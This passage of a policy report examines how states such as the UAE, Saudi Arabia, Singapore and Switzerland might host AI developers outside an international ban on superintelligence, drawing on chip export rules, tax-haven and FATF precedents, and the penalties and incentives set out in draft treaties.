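Saudi Arabia accepted similar terms for its first chips but received no upgrade. It is still in group D:4, and November's rule restored the formal licence requirement for that group.

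| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the larger plans | Up to 500,000 a year, 100,000 of them for G42 | 600,000 over three years, by Humain's account |
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| State-backed AI company since July 2026 | No licence until April 2027 | Licence |
| Government agencies since July 2026 | No licence | Licence |

Humain's expansion with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, involves about 27,000 chips, with Blackwell chips arriving first and the newer Vera Rubin chips in 2027, EconoTimes reported. Humain has approval for 35,000, but it has already used part of that, and newer chips may count as more than one GB300 each. It may well need further approval from BIS before the project is finished. The National says an American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, but this does not exempt the project, because the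 July exemptions for American companies apply only in the UAE.

BIS has not explained why it left Saudi Arabia out. The most likely reason is the UAE's part in the war, since Just Security describes the country as a close and vocal supporter of the American campaign. Saudi Arabia's record on AI chips does not seem worse than the UAE's. Saudi Arabia also never had an investor in World Liberty as important as Sheikh Tahnoon, which critics would consider relevant.

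Just Security doubts that the difference can last, because Saudi Arabia and Israel will both ask for the same treatment. For now, Washington has more power over Humain than over G42 because it can still attach conditions to each sale.

Under the November rule, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore because of the risk of diversion to China, except for companies with an American headquarters or parent. A Singaporean company with a clean record therefore needs a licence to buy chips that G42, which has a history of dealings with Huawei, can buy without one.

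### What the conditions achieved

The conditions changed how G42 behaved. Within about six months of the 2023 licence requirement, G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and accepted an American company on its board, and it later agreed to outside monitoring of its data centres. It might now sell a majority stake to Americans. Few governments have obtained that much from another country's leading technology company without sanctions or force. The conditions worked because G42 wanted the best chips and no other country could supply them.

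However, Washington mostly asked G42 for concessions it could make without much harm to itself. Microsoft's cloud was a good replacement for Huawei's servers, and investing in American data centres may turn out to be profitable. An international agreement would require the UAE to turn away a frontier developer, which could be worth far more to it than a supplier of servers. There has been no test since 2023 of whether the threat of losing chips would be enough to make it do that.

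The conditions also eased for reasons that had little to do with G42's compliance and nothing to do with the dangers of advanced AI. In late March 2026 the State Department still described the shared monitoring system as an idea under exploration. Less than four months later, BIS dropped the licences anyway. In the meantime, the UAE had proved useful in the war with Iran. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House directly after the war began.

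Other parties to an agreement would have reason to worry about this. If they relied on American export controls to keep chips out of a haven, they would be trusting the United States to put the agreement ahead of its other interests in the host, such as air bases or investment. China would be especially unlikely to accept an arrangement that let the United States exempt its own allies. The parties could reduce the risk by deciding jointly on chip exports to non-parties.

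BIS announced the July rule and brought it into force on the same day, without asking for comments, and could cancel it just as quickly. Cancelling it would stop new deliveries, but the chips G42 and the Emirati government had bought by then would stay in Abu Dhabi. That stock can grow for as long as they can buy without a licence.

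## What happened when earlier havens came under pressure?

No state has sheltered an AI developer from an international ban, so the best evidence on how such a state would respond to pressure comes from other fields. Swiss banks, Emirati property and company registries, Singaporean laboratories and cryptocurrency exchanges all gained business because the rules were stricter elsewhere. Foreign governments applied strong pressure in every case except Singapore's.

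### Swiss banks and the United States

Since 1934, Swiss law had made it a crime for bankers to reveal their clients' affairs. Switzerland also did not treat a simple failure to declare income as a crime, so it rarely helped foreign tax authorities. A foreigner could therefore keep money in a Swiss bank and pay no tax at home on what it earned.

The United States broke this arrangement by prosecuting a bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, bankers from UBS, the largest Swiss bank, made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 to discuss clients' Swiss accounts. Some carried encrypted laptops, and staff helped clients open new accounts in the names of sham companies. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million, give up its business with undeclared American accounts and hand over clients' names. Prosecutors agreed to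 drop the charge if the bank kept its promises.

The Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to release the names. It had little choice, because UBS could have lost its American licences if convicted of a crime, and the Swiss government had rescued the bank four months earlier. PBS (2009) reported that UBS disclosed more than 250 clients at first and agreed in August 2009 to disclose a further 4,450. When a Swiss court ruled in January 2010 that the August deal lacked a proper legal basis, parliament turned it into a treaty.

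The disclosures frightened many more people into reporting foreign accounts than had been named. By November 2009 some 14,700 American taxpayers had come forward, although the U.S. Department of Justice had by then successfully prosecuted only six UBS customers from the names it had received.

Other UBS clients moved to smaller Swiss banks. Wegelin, a private bank founded in 1741, took some of them on and believed it was safe because it had no branch outside Switzerland. But it handled its dollar payments through an account in Connecticut, and American authorities seized the money there. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed.

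By then the United States had a more general tool, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Congress passed it in 2010, and it required foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Hardly any international bank could afford that, and Switzerland agreed to cooperate in 2013. Other countries wanted the same information, and in 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common standard for exchanging it automatically. Switzerland sent its first data under that standard in 2018.

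### Where the deposits went

The G20, a group of large economies, had tried a weaker approach in between. In April 2009 it threatened sanctions against tax havens that did not sign at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information on request. Tax havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third of that year's treaties were with other tax havens and did not help any government collect taxes. The treaties were also hard to use, because a government requesting information had to name the taxpayer and already have good grounds for suspicion.

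Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured the treaties' effects using confidential quarterly data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data covered deposits in 13 tax havens from late 2003 to mid-2011, broken down by the depositor's country. They showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries agreed in August 2009 to share information. Johannesen and Zucman compared the change in deposits after a treaty with the change over the same months where a country and a haven had no treaty. Their main sample had 1,285 country-haven pairs.

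A treaty between a country and a tax haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Johannesen and Zucman assume that tax evaders owned around half of the money, since companies with nothing to hide also use these banks. On that assumption, evaders probably withdrew about 22% of their deposits. Little of that money seems to have returned to their home countries. Each extra treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in every tax haven with which it had no treaty, but had no such effect in havens where it did have a treaty.

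An increase of 1.2% is small, but it applies to many havens at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that French residents hold $10 billion in Switzerland and $90 billion in other tax havens, none of which has a treaty with France. A French–Swiss treaty would take $1.1 billion out of Switzerland, and nearly all of it, about $1.08 billion, would move to the other havens.

Deposits in the 18 tax havens that report to the Bank for International Settlements stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, despite the many new treaties. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Switzerland had some of the largest losses and Singapore some of the largest gains, so pressure on one of the four states considered here probably helped another.

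Johannesen and Zucman also checked deposits that banks hold with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties made no difference to them. Some other trouble in the treaty-signing havens is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in other deposits. The evidence that money shifted to other havens is weaker. When they controlled for any yearly changes in each haven and each depositor's country, the modest fall remained but they could no longer detect the shift. Shell companies also make the data less reliable, because the deposits of a French saver who uses a Panamanian company are recorded as belonging to Panama.

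Johannesen and Zucman concluded that a single comprehensive agreement would work better than one treaty at a time. Automatic exchange came close to that, since more than 100 jurisdictions took part, and it seems to have worked much better than the separate treaties. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute that Zucman directs, estimated in 2023 that households still kept wealth worth about a tenth of world output offshore. It also estimated that only around a quarter of that wealth escaped tax, compared with nearly all of it a decade before.

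The United States never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It receives data under FATCA and sends back much less, and some evidence suggests that foreign deposits have moved there as a result. No other country could threaten American banks as Washington had threatened Swiss ones.

### The UAE on the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Countries that do not cooperate go on its black list, and those that have promised reforms go on its grey list. The UAE was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024.

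The UAE was attractive because its officials asked few questions. Transparency International's *Unfinished business* describes leaked records from 2018 that linked at least 800 Dubai properties to 334 Nigerian politicians, officials and their associates. Many foreign owners had used their own names. FATF's 2020 evaluation, *United Arab Emirates' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, credited the country with stronger laws, but Emirati prosecutors brought few money-laundering cases for a financial centre of that size.

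Many banks apply extra checks to customers from a country on the FATF grey list, because their compliance software raises the country's risk rating when the list comes out. FATF does not ask banks to do this, and being on the list carries no formal penalty.

To get off FATF's grey list, the UAE requested more help from foreign investigators, gave its financial intelligence unit more staff and money, fined companies that broke the rules, and prosecuted more money laundering, according to FATF's *Pays soumis à une surveillance renforcée* (2024). FATF had already raised three of the country's ratings the year before (*The United Arab Emirates' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2023). The National's *The merit in UAE's removal from the financial grey list* (2024) reports confiscations of more than $354 million between March 2022 and July 2023.

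Transparency International doubts that the reforms were substantial. Estate agents, accountants and other professionals outside finance filed 1,076 suspicious transaction reports in 2022, up from 366, but property sales nearly doubled in the same period. The financial intelligence unit produced only 200 intelligence reports that year and gave the police 12 cases involving crimes abroad. In early 2023 the UAE refused to extradite the Gupta brothers, whom South Africa accuses of large-scale bribery. Emirati officials reportedly lobbied FATF's members. In April 2024 the European Parliament blocked a proposal to take the UAE off the EU's list, and it stayed there until 2025.

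There is little evidence that the listing did much damage to the UAE's economy. The IMF paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listed countries lose capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP on average, including foreign direct investment worth 3% of GDP. For the UAE, with an economy of about $500 billion, that would have been around $38 billion a year, including $15 billion of direct investment. But direct investment rose by 10% in 2022, to $22.7 billion. fDi Intelligence counted record numbers of foreign investment projects in both 2022 and 2023, even in financial and legal services, where a bad reputation should hurt most.

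*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a more recent study, finds a smaller average effect. It covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on FATF's list. It estimates how much money each country would have received without the listing, and separately tests for a sudden drop on the day FATF published its decision. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or roughly $1.6 to $3.3 billion a quarter for an economy the size of the UAE's. Countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

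Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest losses in emerging economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. The UAE is very open, so its record investment is surprising. High oil prices and Russian money that arrived after the invasion of Ukraine probably hid some of the cost. Investment might have grown faster without the listing, and banks in the UAE faced extra costs. Bloomberg's *UAE Removed From Watchdog’s Dirty Money List in Fast Turnaround* (2024) quoted a prediction that interbank fees would fall once the country was off the list.

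The UAE changed its laws and enforcement under a threat that had so far done it little harm, which suggests its rulers care a good deal about their standing with foreign banks. But, as with G42's concessions to Washington, they could meet FATF's demands without giving up much business, and the property market boomed throughout.

### Stem-cell scientists in Singapore

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any type of cell in the body. Because scientists obtain them by destroying embryos, the US government would pay only for work on cell lines that already existed. All such research stayed legal, and states, companies and charities could still fund it. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

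Singapore offered money, new laboratories and clear rules. It had begun a large biomedical programme in 2000, a year before the American decision, and committed several billion Singapore dollars to it over the decade, though only a small part went to stem cells. The first part of Biopolis, a research campus, opened in 2003 at a cost of about S$500 million. A 2004 law banned cloning to produce babies but let scientists work on embryos up to 14 days old.

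Most of Singapore's best-known recruits were not American stem-cell researchers escaping the US funding limit. Alan Colman, who had helped to clone Dolly the sheep, came from Britain in 2002 to join a Singaporean stem-cell company. Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins moved from the US National Cancer Institute in 2006, but they worked mainly on cancer in mice. In 2010 the government tied more of its research funding to cooperation with industry. Several prominent foreign scientists left soon afterwards, including Copeland and Jenkins, who went to Texas in 2011.

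Publication records give a better idea of how much research moved. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and noted where their authors worked. It compared these with papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that emerged at about the same time and that no government restricted.

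| Share of the world's papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| All countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Singapore's share of papers was four times what would be expected from its work in the other two fields. That was still only about 74 papers in twelve years, and some would have appeared without the American limit, because Singapore had started its programme before the limit was imposed.

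The United States lost little overall, according to Vakili and colleagues, partly because American states provided $250 million in 2007 alone. The loss was larger at first. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked who built on the field's founding papers, again using RNA interference for comparison. American follow-up work was 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities found other funding, and many Americans worked with partners abroad. The two results are compatible because a temporary dip can disappear in a total that runs to 2010.

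Research shifted most in the area the policy targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues report that Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of this work fell while the share of permissive countries rose, especially between 2002 and 2005.

The bottom row of the table may be more relevant to an AI agreement than Singapore's. Countries in that group, such as Germany and Japan, typically outlawed much of the research instead of declining to pay for it, and their share of it was less than half their share of the other fields. A ban thus seems to reduce a country's research much more than a funding limit does. But the parties to an AI agreement would want the banned research to stop everywhere, and here permissive countries gained share.

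Nobody punished Singapore for serving as a haven, and American scientists could legally visit, collaborate and publish with colleagues there. The parties to an AI agreement would probably forbid such cooperation, which would make a haven less attractive to researchers who hoped to go home.

### Binance and the UAE

Cryptocurrency exchanges can move more easily than laboratories because they consist mostly of software. Changpeng Zhao founded Binance, the largest exchange, in China in 2017 and moved it to Japan within months, when China banned such exchanges. After a warning from the Japanese regulator in 2018, Binance announced a move to Malta, whose regulator later said it had never licensed the company. For some time Binance claimed to have no headquarters.

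In December 2021 Binance withdrew its application for a licence in Singapore and signed a cooperation agreement with a Dubai government body. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, settled in Dubai. Dubai was setting up a regulator for digital assets, and the UAE had low taxes and no extradition treaty with the United States.

American prosecutors could charge Binance because it served American customers. The company opened a separate exchange for Americans in 2019, but it quietly kept many of its biggest American traders on the main one and helped some of them hide their locations. These customers brought in more than $1 billion in profit. Investigators also found that Binance had let users in Iran and other sanctioned places trade with Americans. In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion,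 leave the American market and accept outside monitors for several years.

The UAE did not hand Zhao over. He flew to Seattle, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison in 2024. Staying in Dubai would presumably have kept him out of prison, but his company would have struggled to keep its banks and large institutional customers while fighting the US government. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the rival exchange FTX from the Bahamas, had less choice. The Bahamas has an extradition treaty with the United States, and its police arrested him in December 2022 and sent him to New York nine days later.

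American prosecution changed how Binance did business, but the company kept its base in the UAE and remained the world's largest exchange. In October 2025, President Trump pardoned Zhao. MGX had previously used the Trump family's digital currency to invest in Binance. Abu Dhabi's financial regulator gave Binance full approval that December.

Binance could make a deal because most of its business was legal once it checked its customers properly. A developer whose main activity was a banned training run would have nothing similar to offer. It could stop, or carry on and accept that its staff might never travel safely.

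Singapore has since become stricter. In June 2025 its central bank ordered local cryptocurrency companies that served only foreign customers to get a licence or stop, and warned that it would rarely grant one. Some companies were reportedly considering a move to Dubai or Hong Kong.

### How far this applies to AI

UBS, Wegelin and Binance all gave way because the United States controlled something they could not replace. The two banks depended on dollar payments, and Binance depended on customers, banks and the freedom of its founder, Changpeng Zhao, to travel. The United States put most of the pressure on the companies and left the host governments to decide whether to defend them. Switzerland decided not to. The UAE did not hand over Zhao, but it did little to protect Binance from the penalty.

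A frontier developer depends on chips at least as heavily as a Swiss bank depends on dollars, and only a few companies can make those chips. This dependence should also make it harder for developers to move to another haven when their host comes under pressure. Money can move to any of about 50 tax havens overnight, but a developer that loses its host needs another with thousands of working chips, and most countries have too few.

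Washington could threaten UBS with almost immediate ruin by cutting off its access to dollars. But a haven that lost its chip supplies would feel the effect much more slowly, because the chips it already had would keep working.

Time is a problem in the other cases too.

| Case | Pressure began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | American court authorised a demand for names, June 2008 | First client names, February 2009 | 8 months |
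| Swiss secrecy for foreigners in general | The same demand | First automatic exchange, 2018 | 10 years |
| UAE grey list | FATF evaluation, April 2020 | Reforms and removal, February 2024 | Nearly 4 years |
| Binance | American investigation, 2018 | Guilty plea, November 2023 | About 5 years |

Even the eight months in the UBS case would be far too slow, since one of the approved batches of 35,000 chips could pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in eight hours. Governments would probably move faster against a danger they took as seriously as a nuclear one. The United States relied on prosecutors and tax law against undeclared bank accounts because nobody thought the accounts could kill large numbers of people. These cases are also famous ones, so they leave out havens that gave in quietly or that nobody pressured.

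Partial enforcement is also less useful against AI development than against tax evasion. If a campaign against bank secrecy recovers half of the hidden money, governments get half of the benefit. An AI agreement that stopped nine developers out of ten might still fail, because the tenth could build the system that the parties were trying to prevent.

If four states could each host a developer, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is only 0.9^4, or about 66%. With twenty such states it would be 12%. In reality the decisions would affect one another. Each refusal would leave a developer with fewer places to go and more reason to pay whatever the remaining states asked, much as deposits moved to the tax havens with the fewest treaties. But the parties to the agreement would also have fewer governments to watch, and could concentrate their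 pressure on those.

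## What could an agreement threaten or offer to bring such states in?

The parties to an agreement would need these states to join early, or to expect enough trouble from staying out that they turned developers away. The kind of pressure that eventually changed Swiss banking would be too slow, because a developer with a few thousand chips could break a strict cap within days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses AI chips as both an offer and a threat, since only parties may keep large groups of them, and only under supervision.

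### The penalties in the draft treaty

Article I would require each party to help, or at least not obstruct, other parties' reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. Article VI would bar parties from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party unless the agreement's technical body approved. The body would review those sales with a presumption of denial, and chip sales between parties with a presumption of approval.

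The rule also covers ordinary electronics. The technical body would have to authorise and track sales to non-parties of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, and of the equipment for making it. This would barely affect Abu Dhabi, which makes no advanced chips. But Singapore would be risking a large, established chip industry to host one developer. That industry includes a new plant that the Taiwanese company UMC built for 22- and 28-nanometre chips.

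Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside party states. Scher and colleagues note that the parties could end these rentals too, and cut non-parties off from AI models offered over the internet. Losing the models would probably hurt all four states sooner than a chip embargo, because their companies and ministries already use American models.

MIRI suggests further penalties in a reply to critics who doubt that an agreement could work with some states outside it. Parties could ban imports of AI services from non-parties, restrict their AI industries' access to raw materials, and arrest researchers who went abroad to do banned work. They could also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a haven would have to offer higher salaries to recruit them.

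Article X encourages parties to gather intelligence on non-parties but does not require it, because Scher and colleagues expect every party to want the information anyway. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, such as an engineer in Riyadh who reported a secret training run. The draft's inspections at 24 hours' notice would not help much, since a non-party would have no duty to admit the inspectors.

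Article XII covers what parties may do if they find credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence. They would normally begin with:

- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

If these measures failed, a party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The party would publish what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. It could act without anyone's permission, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

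The draft describes force as a last resort but lets parties skip the earlier steps in emergencies. Parties might routinely use that exception against a haven with a large stock of chips, because sanctions take months to work and a training run there could pass the draft's cap within hours. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above the cap is aimed at superintelligence, so a government could claim grounds to attack a site that had trained a model much weaker than those already on sale. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent this, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the attack was proportionate.

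### Chips as the reward for joining

A state that joined could keep its chips, buy more and use them to run existing models, as long as inspectors could check that nobody was training a banned one. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear energy, where a state without nuclear weapons may have reactors and fuel if it accepts inspections.

This offer is substantial for the Gulf states because much of their planned capacity is meant to run models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity at Stargate UAE costs $37.9 billion. If a secure supply of chips let the owner earn 10% a year on that investment, it would be worth about $3.8 billion a year. In the earlier invented example, membership worth $3 billion a year was enough to remove the incentive to host.

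Joining would cost little in fees, since the members of the Executive Council would pay the agreement's regular budget. MIRI worries that the cost of monitoring may still deter small states, and suggests that the founding members pay most of it in the early years.

The larger drawback is that a state could not easily reverse its decision to join. Within 120 days, it would have to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. If it later withdrew, it would have to hand over or disable those chips during its year of notice, and the other parties could still take protective action against it afterwards. This suits the other parties, who don't want a state to collect chips as a member and then leave. But it would also give a ruler who was unsure about the agreement a reason to stay out and keep buying chips. The parties could discourage this by limiting chip sales before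 the agreement took effect.

### Two other ways to keep outsiders in line

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not meet the standards. A state that later complied could start buying again. Belfield expects members to refuse chips to a "compute haven" (a term modelled on "tax haven") because such a state would undercut their security and their companies.

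Compliant states would gain more under this arrangement than under the Scher draft, because they could host frontier training as well as run existing models. It would also need fewer founding members. Belfield lists five places that matter most to the supply of advanced chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China would probably be outside the arrangement.

Belfield's argument depends on chips ageing quickly. A company that cannot buy each new generation soon falls behind its competitors, so a state gains little by stockpiling. This holds only while the competitors keep training. Under a strict cap like the Scher draft's, they would have stopped, and a haven could keep advancing on old chips. Denying it new chips would therefore be a weaker threat under that draft than under Belfield's plan.

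A third proposal, from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), needs no treaty. The paper argues that any great power that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The response would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres or power plants. The paper also recommends that governments track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium.

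The proposal is mainly about the United States and China, which could each sabotage the other. None of the four states could do the same to a great power, so the threat would be mostly one-sided. It would also be hard to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The UAE is considering underground sites because of Iranian missiles, but under this kind of deterrence other governments might suspect it of preparing to protect a banned project. Inspections could reassure them.

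| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The United States and China first | The main chip-producing states | Nobody |
| Penalty for a haven | No chips, then sanctions | No advanced chips | Sabotage |
| Reward for complying | Chips for running existing models | Chips for frontier training too | Safety from attack |
| Last resort | Military action | Denial of chips | Military action |

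### How the ozone treaty brought outsiders in

The best precedent for using trade to recruit members is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. From 1990, parties could not import the main chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. The treaty also restricted trade in products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, producers outside the treaty had fewer places to sell.

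In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to safer chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Of the four states, Switzerland joined first, in 1988, followed by Singapore and the UAE in 1989 and Saudi Arabia in 1993.

MIRI's proposed ban on AI services from non-parties would work in much the same way, by taking away a haven's customers. It would matter most to a developer that relied on sales. One funded by a rich sovereign wealth fund might not need foreign sales for years. Companies also had good substitutes for most ozone-destroying chemicals by the early 1990s, so countries gave up little by joining the Montreal Protocol. A state that believed advanced AI would transform its economy would expect to give up far more by joining an AI agreement.

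The protocol also let a non-party avoid the trade limits if it showed that it was already obeying the treaty's controls. An AI agreement with the same exemption could let Switzerland keep buying chips during its slow ratification if it stopped restricted work at once. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for Taiwan, which accepts nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

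### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, combined a restriction with an offer. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed other members to share it.

The offer did not persuade India, which tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and gradually closed off trade with states that refused full inspections. This slowed India's civilian programme, but India built a nuclear arsenal anyway. In 2008 the group exempted India from the main restriction at the request of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership. After almost forty years outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India regained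 much of the trade without joining it.

Scher and colleagues credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But they think a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because a single failure could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. They therefore propose stronger duties to prevent work on superintelligence anywhere, and an explicit threat of force.

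The UAE's nuclear deal is a more encouraging example. In 2009 it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its soil, in an agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology. A South Korean consortium then built four reactors in Abu Dhabi that now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The Scher draft would offer the UAE a similar trade, in which it gives up the dangerous part of a technology and gets the part it wants.

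The deal also allowed the UAE to ask for new terms if Washington gave a neighbour better ones. Saudi Arabia has long resisted giving up enrichment. The two countries would probably compare their AI offers too, and a concession to one could lead the other to ask for new terms.

### Offers suited to the four states

The parties' cheapest offer would be the prestige of hosting the agreement's institutions. The agreement would need a headquarters, inspectors and laboratories anyway, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has in Vienna. Geneva would be an obvious choice, and Singapore could host an office for Asia. Abu Dhabi already has the headquarters of the International Renewable Energy Agency. Hosting such an institution would bring in far less money than hosting a frontier developer, but it would make leaving the agreement embarrassing.

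The Gulf states could also host the great powers' own chips. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Hosting the chips would give the UAE paying tenants for its planned five-gigawatt campus, doing work that the agreement allows. But it would also put a huge stock of chips within reach of a possible haven, so it would be safe only if the parties could disable the chips remotely.

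A share in a joint AI project might appeal to a state that fears depending on foreign models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build frontier models together, with guaranteed access for members. It argues that these countries must otherwise rely on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. Gulf money would be useful to such a project. The paper projected that a leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, which already looks low next to the estimate for Stargate UAE.

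A strict cap would forbid the project from training frontier models, at least at first. But Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. The parties could promise early members a share in that project, which would give a small state a reason to help preserve the agreement. The promise would be worth little to a ruler who expected the ban to last for decades.

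For the two Gulf states, protection from missiles may be worth more than any of this. In October 2025, after Israel bombed Doha, President Trump signed an order declaring that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. A similar promise to the UAE or Saudi Arabia could depend on their staying in the agreement. It would persuade them to stay only if they believed that Washington would withdraw it if they left, and a president can revoke such an order at any time. Singapore and Switzerland need a guarantee less and would probably care more about stable tariffs.

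Generous offers can also encourage blackmail. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and help with two reactors if it froze its nuclear programme, and the deal collapsed within a decade. If the parties paid the most to the states that seemed keenest to host a developer, other states would learn to feign interest. Offering similar terms to every state that joined by a fixed date would reduce this problem but cost more.

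### Can the parties act against a state that never agreed?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. If Saudi Arabia did not join an agreement, it would break no promise by allowing a training run that other states had banned.

Most of the draft's penalties do not depend on such a promise. A government can generally deny chip exports or visas to whomever it likes. World trade rules limit discrimination between countries but contain an exception for essential security interests.

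The Security Council could go further, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including all four states. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whatever treaties they had signed. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on AI training. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. This would answer the objection about consent better than anything in the draft, which mentions the Council mainly as a step before using force.

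Force is harder to justify legally. The UN Charter forbids it except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is not an armed attack, and any danger it created might be months away or never come. Scher and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may have to begin before one exists.

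The precedents cited for using force include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that doing so is lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. Iran and Iraq had also both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas a haven would have made no such commitment.

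Parties to the draft would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but that promise could not bind the host or its allies outside the agreement. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country promised to treat an attack on the other as an attack on itself. The UAE hosts American troops near its largest AI site, so a Chinese strike there could start a much larger war.

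*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the threat of force on practical grounds. It argues that any government that understood the danger would want to join, and that one that did not would still hesitate to defy a coalition of the great powers. It adds that clear warnings in advance would make the use of force less likely. This is persuasive for four states that depend so heavily on trade and foreign protection, but only if the coalition is united and its members are plainly frightened themselves.

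### A rule written by two powers

A state that accepts the need for limits might still resent who sets them. Belfield expects a chip agreement to draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia, large chip buyers without strict rules of their own, as examples of states that might object.

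The Scher draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because its training limits also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would still own the best existing models and most of the world's chips. They would also control the rules, because an amendment would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on it, and the other parties could only make recommendations. Swiss voters would be approving both the present limits and any that Washington and Beijing later chose, which would be hard to defend in a referendum.

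Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly, that it can admit new members, and that other parties can take part in some of its discussions. They also think that an agreement would fail without the two powers, and that its structure should therefore reflect their importance. This explains why each needs a veto, but not why nobody else should have a vote. The two powers could give ordinary parties a say on amendments while keeping their own vetoes.

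### An American ban without China

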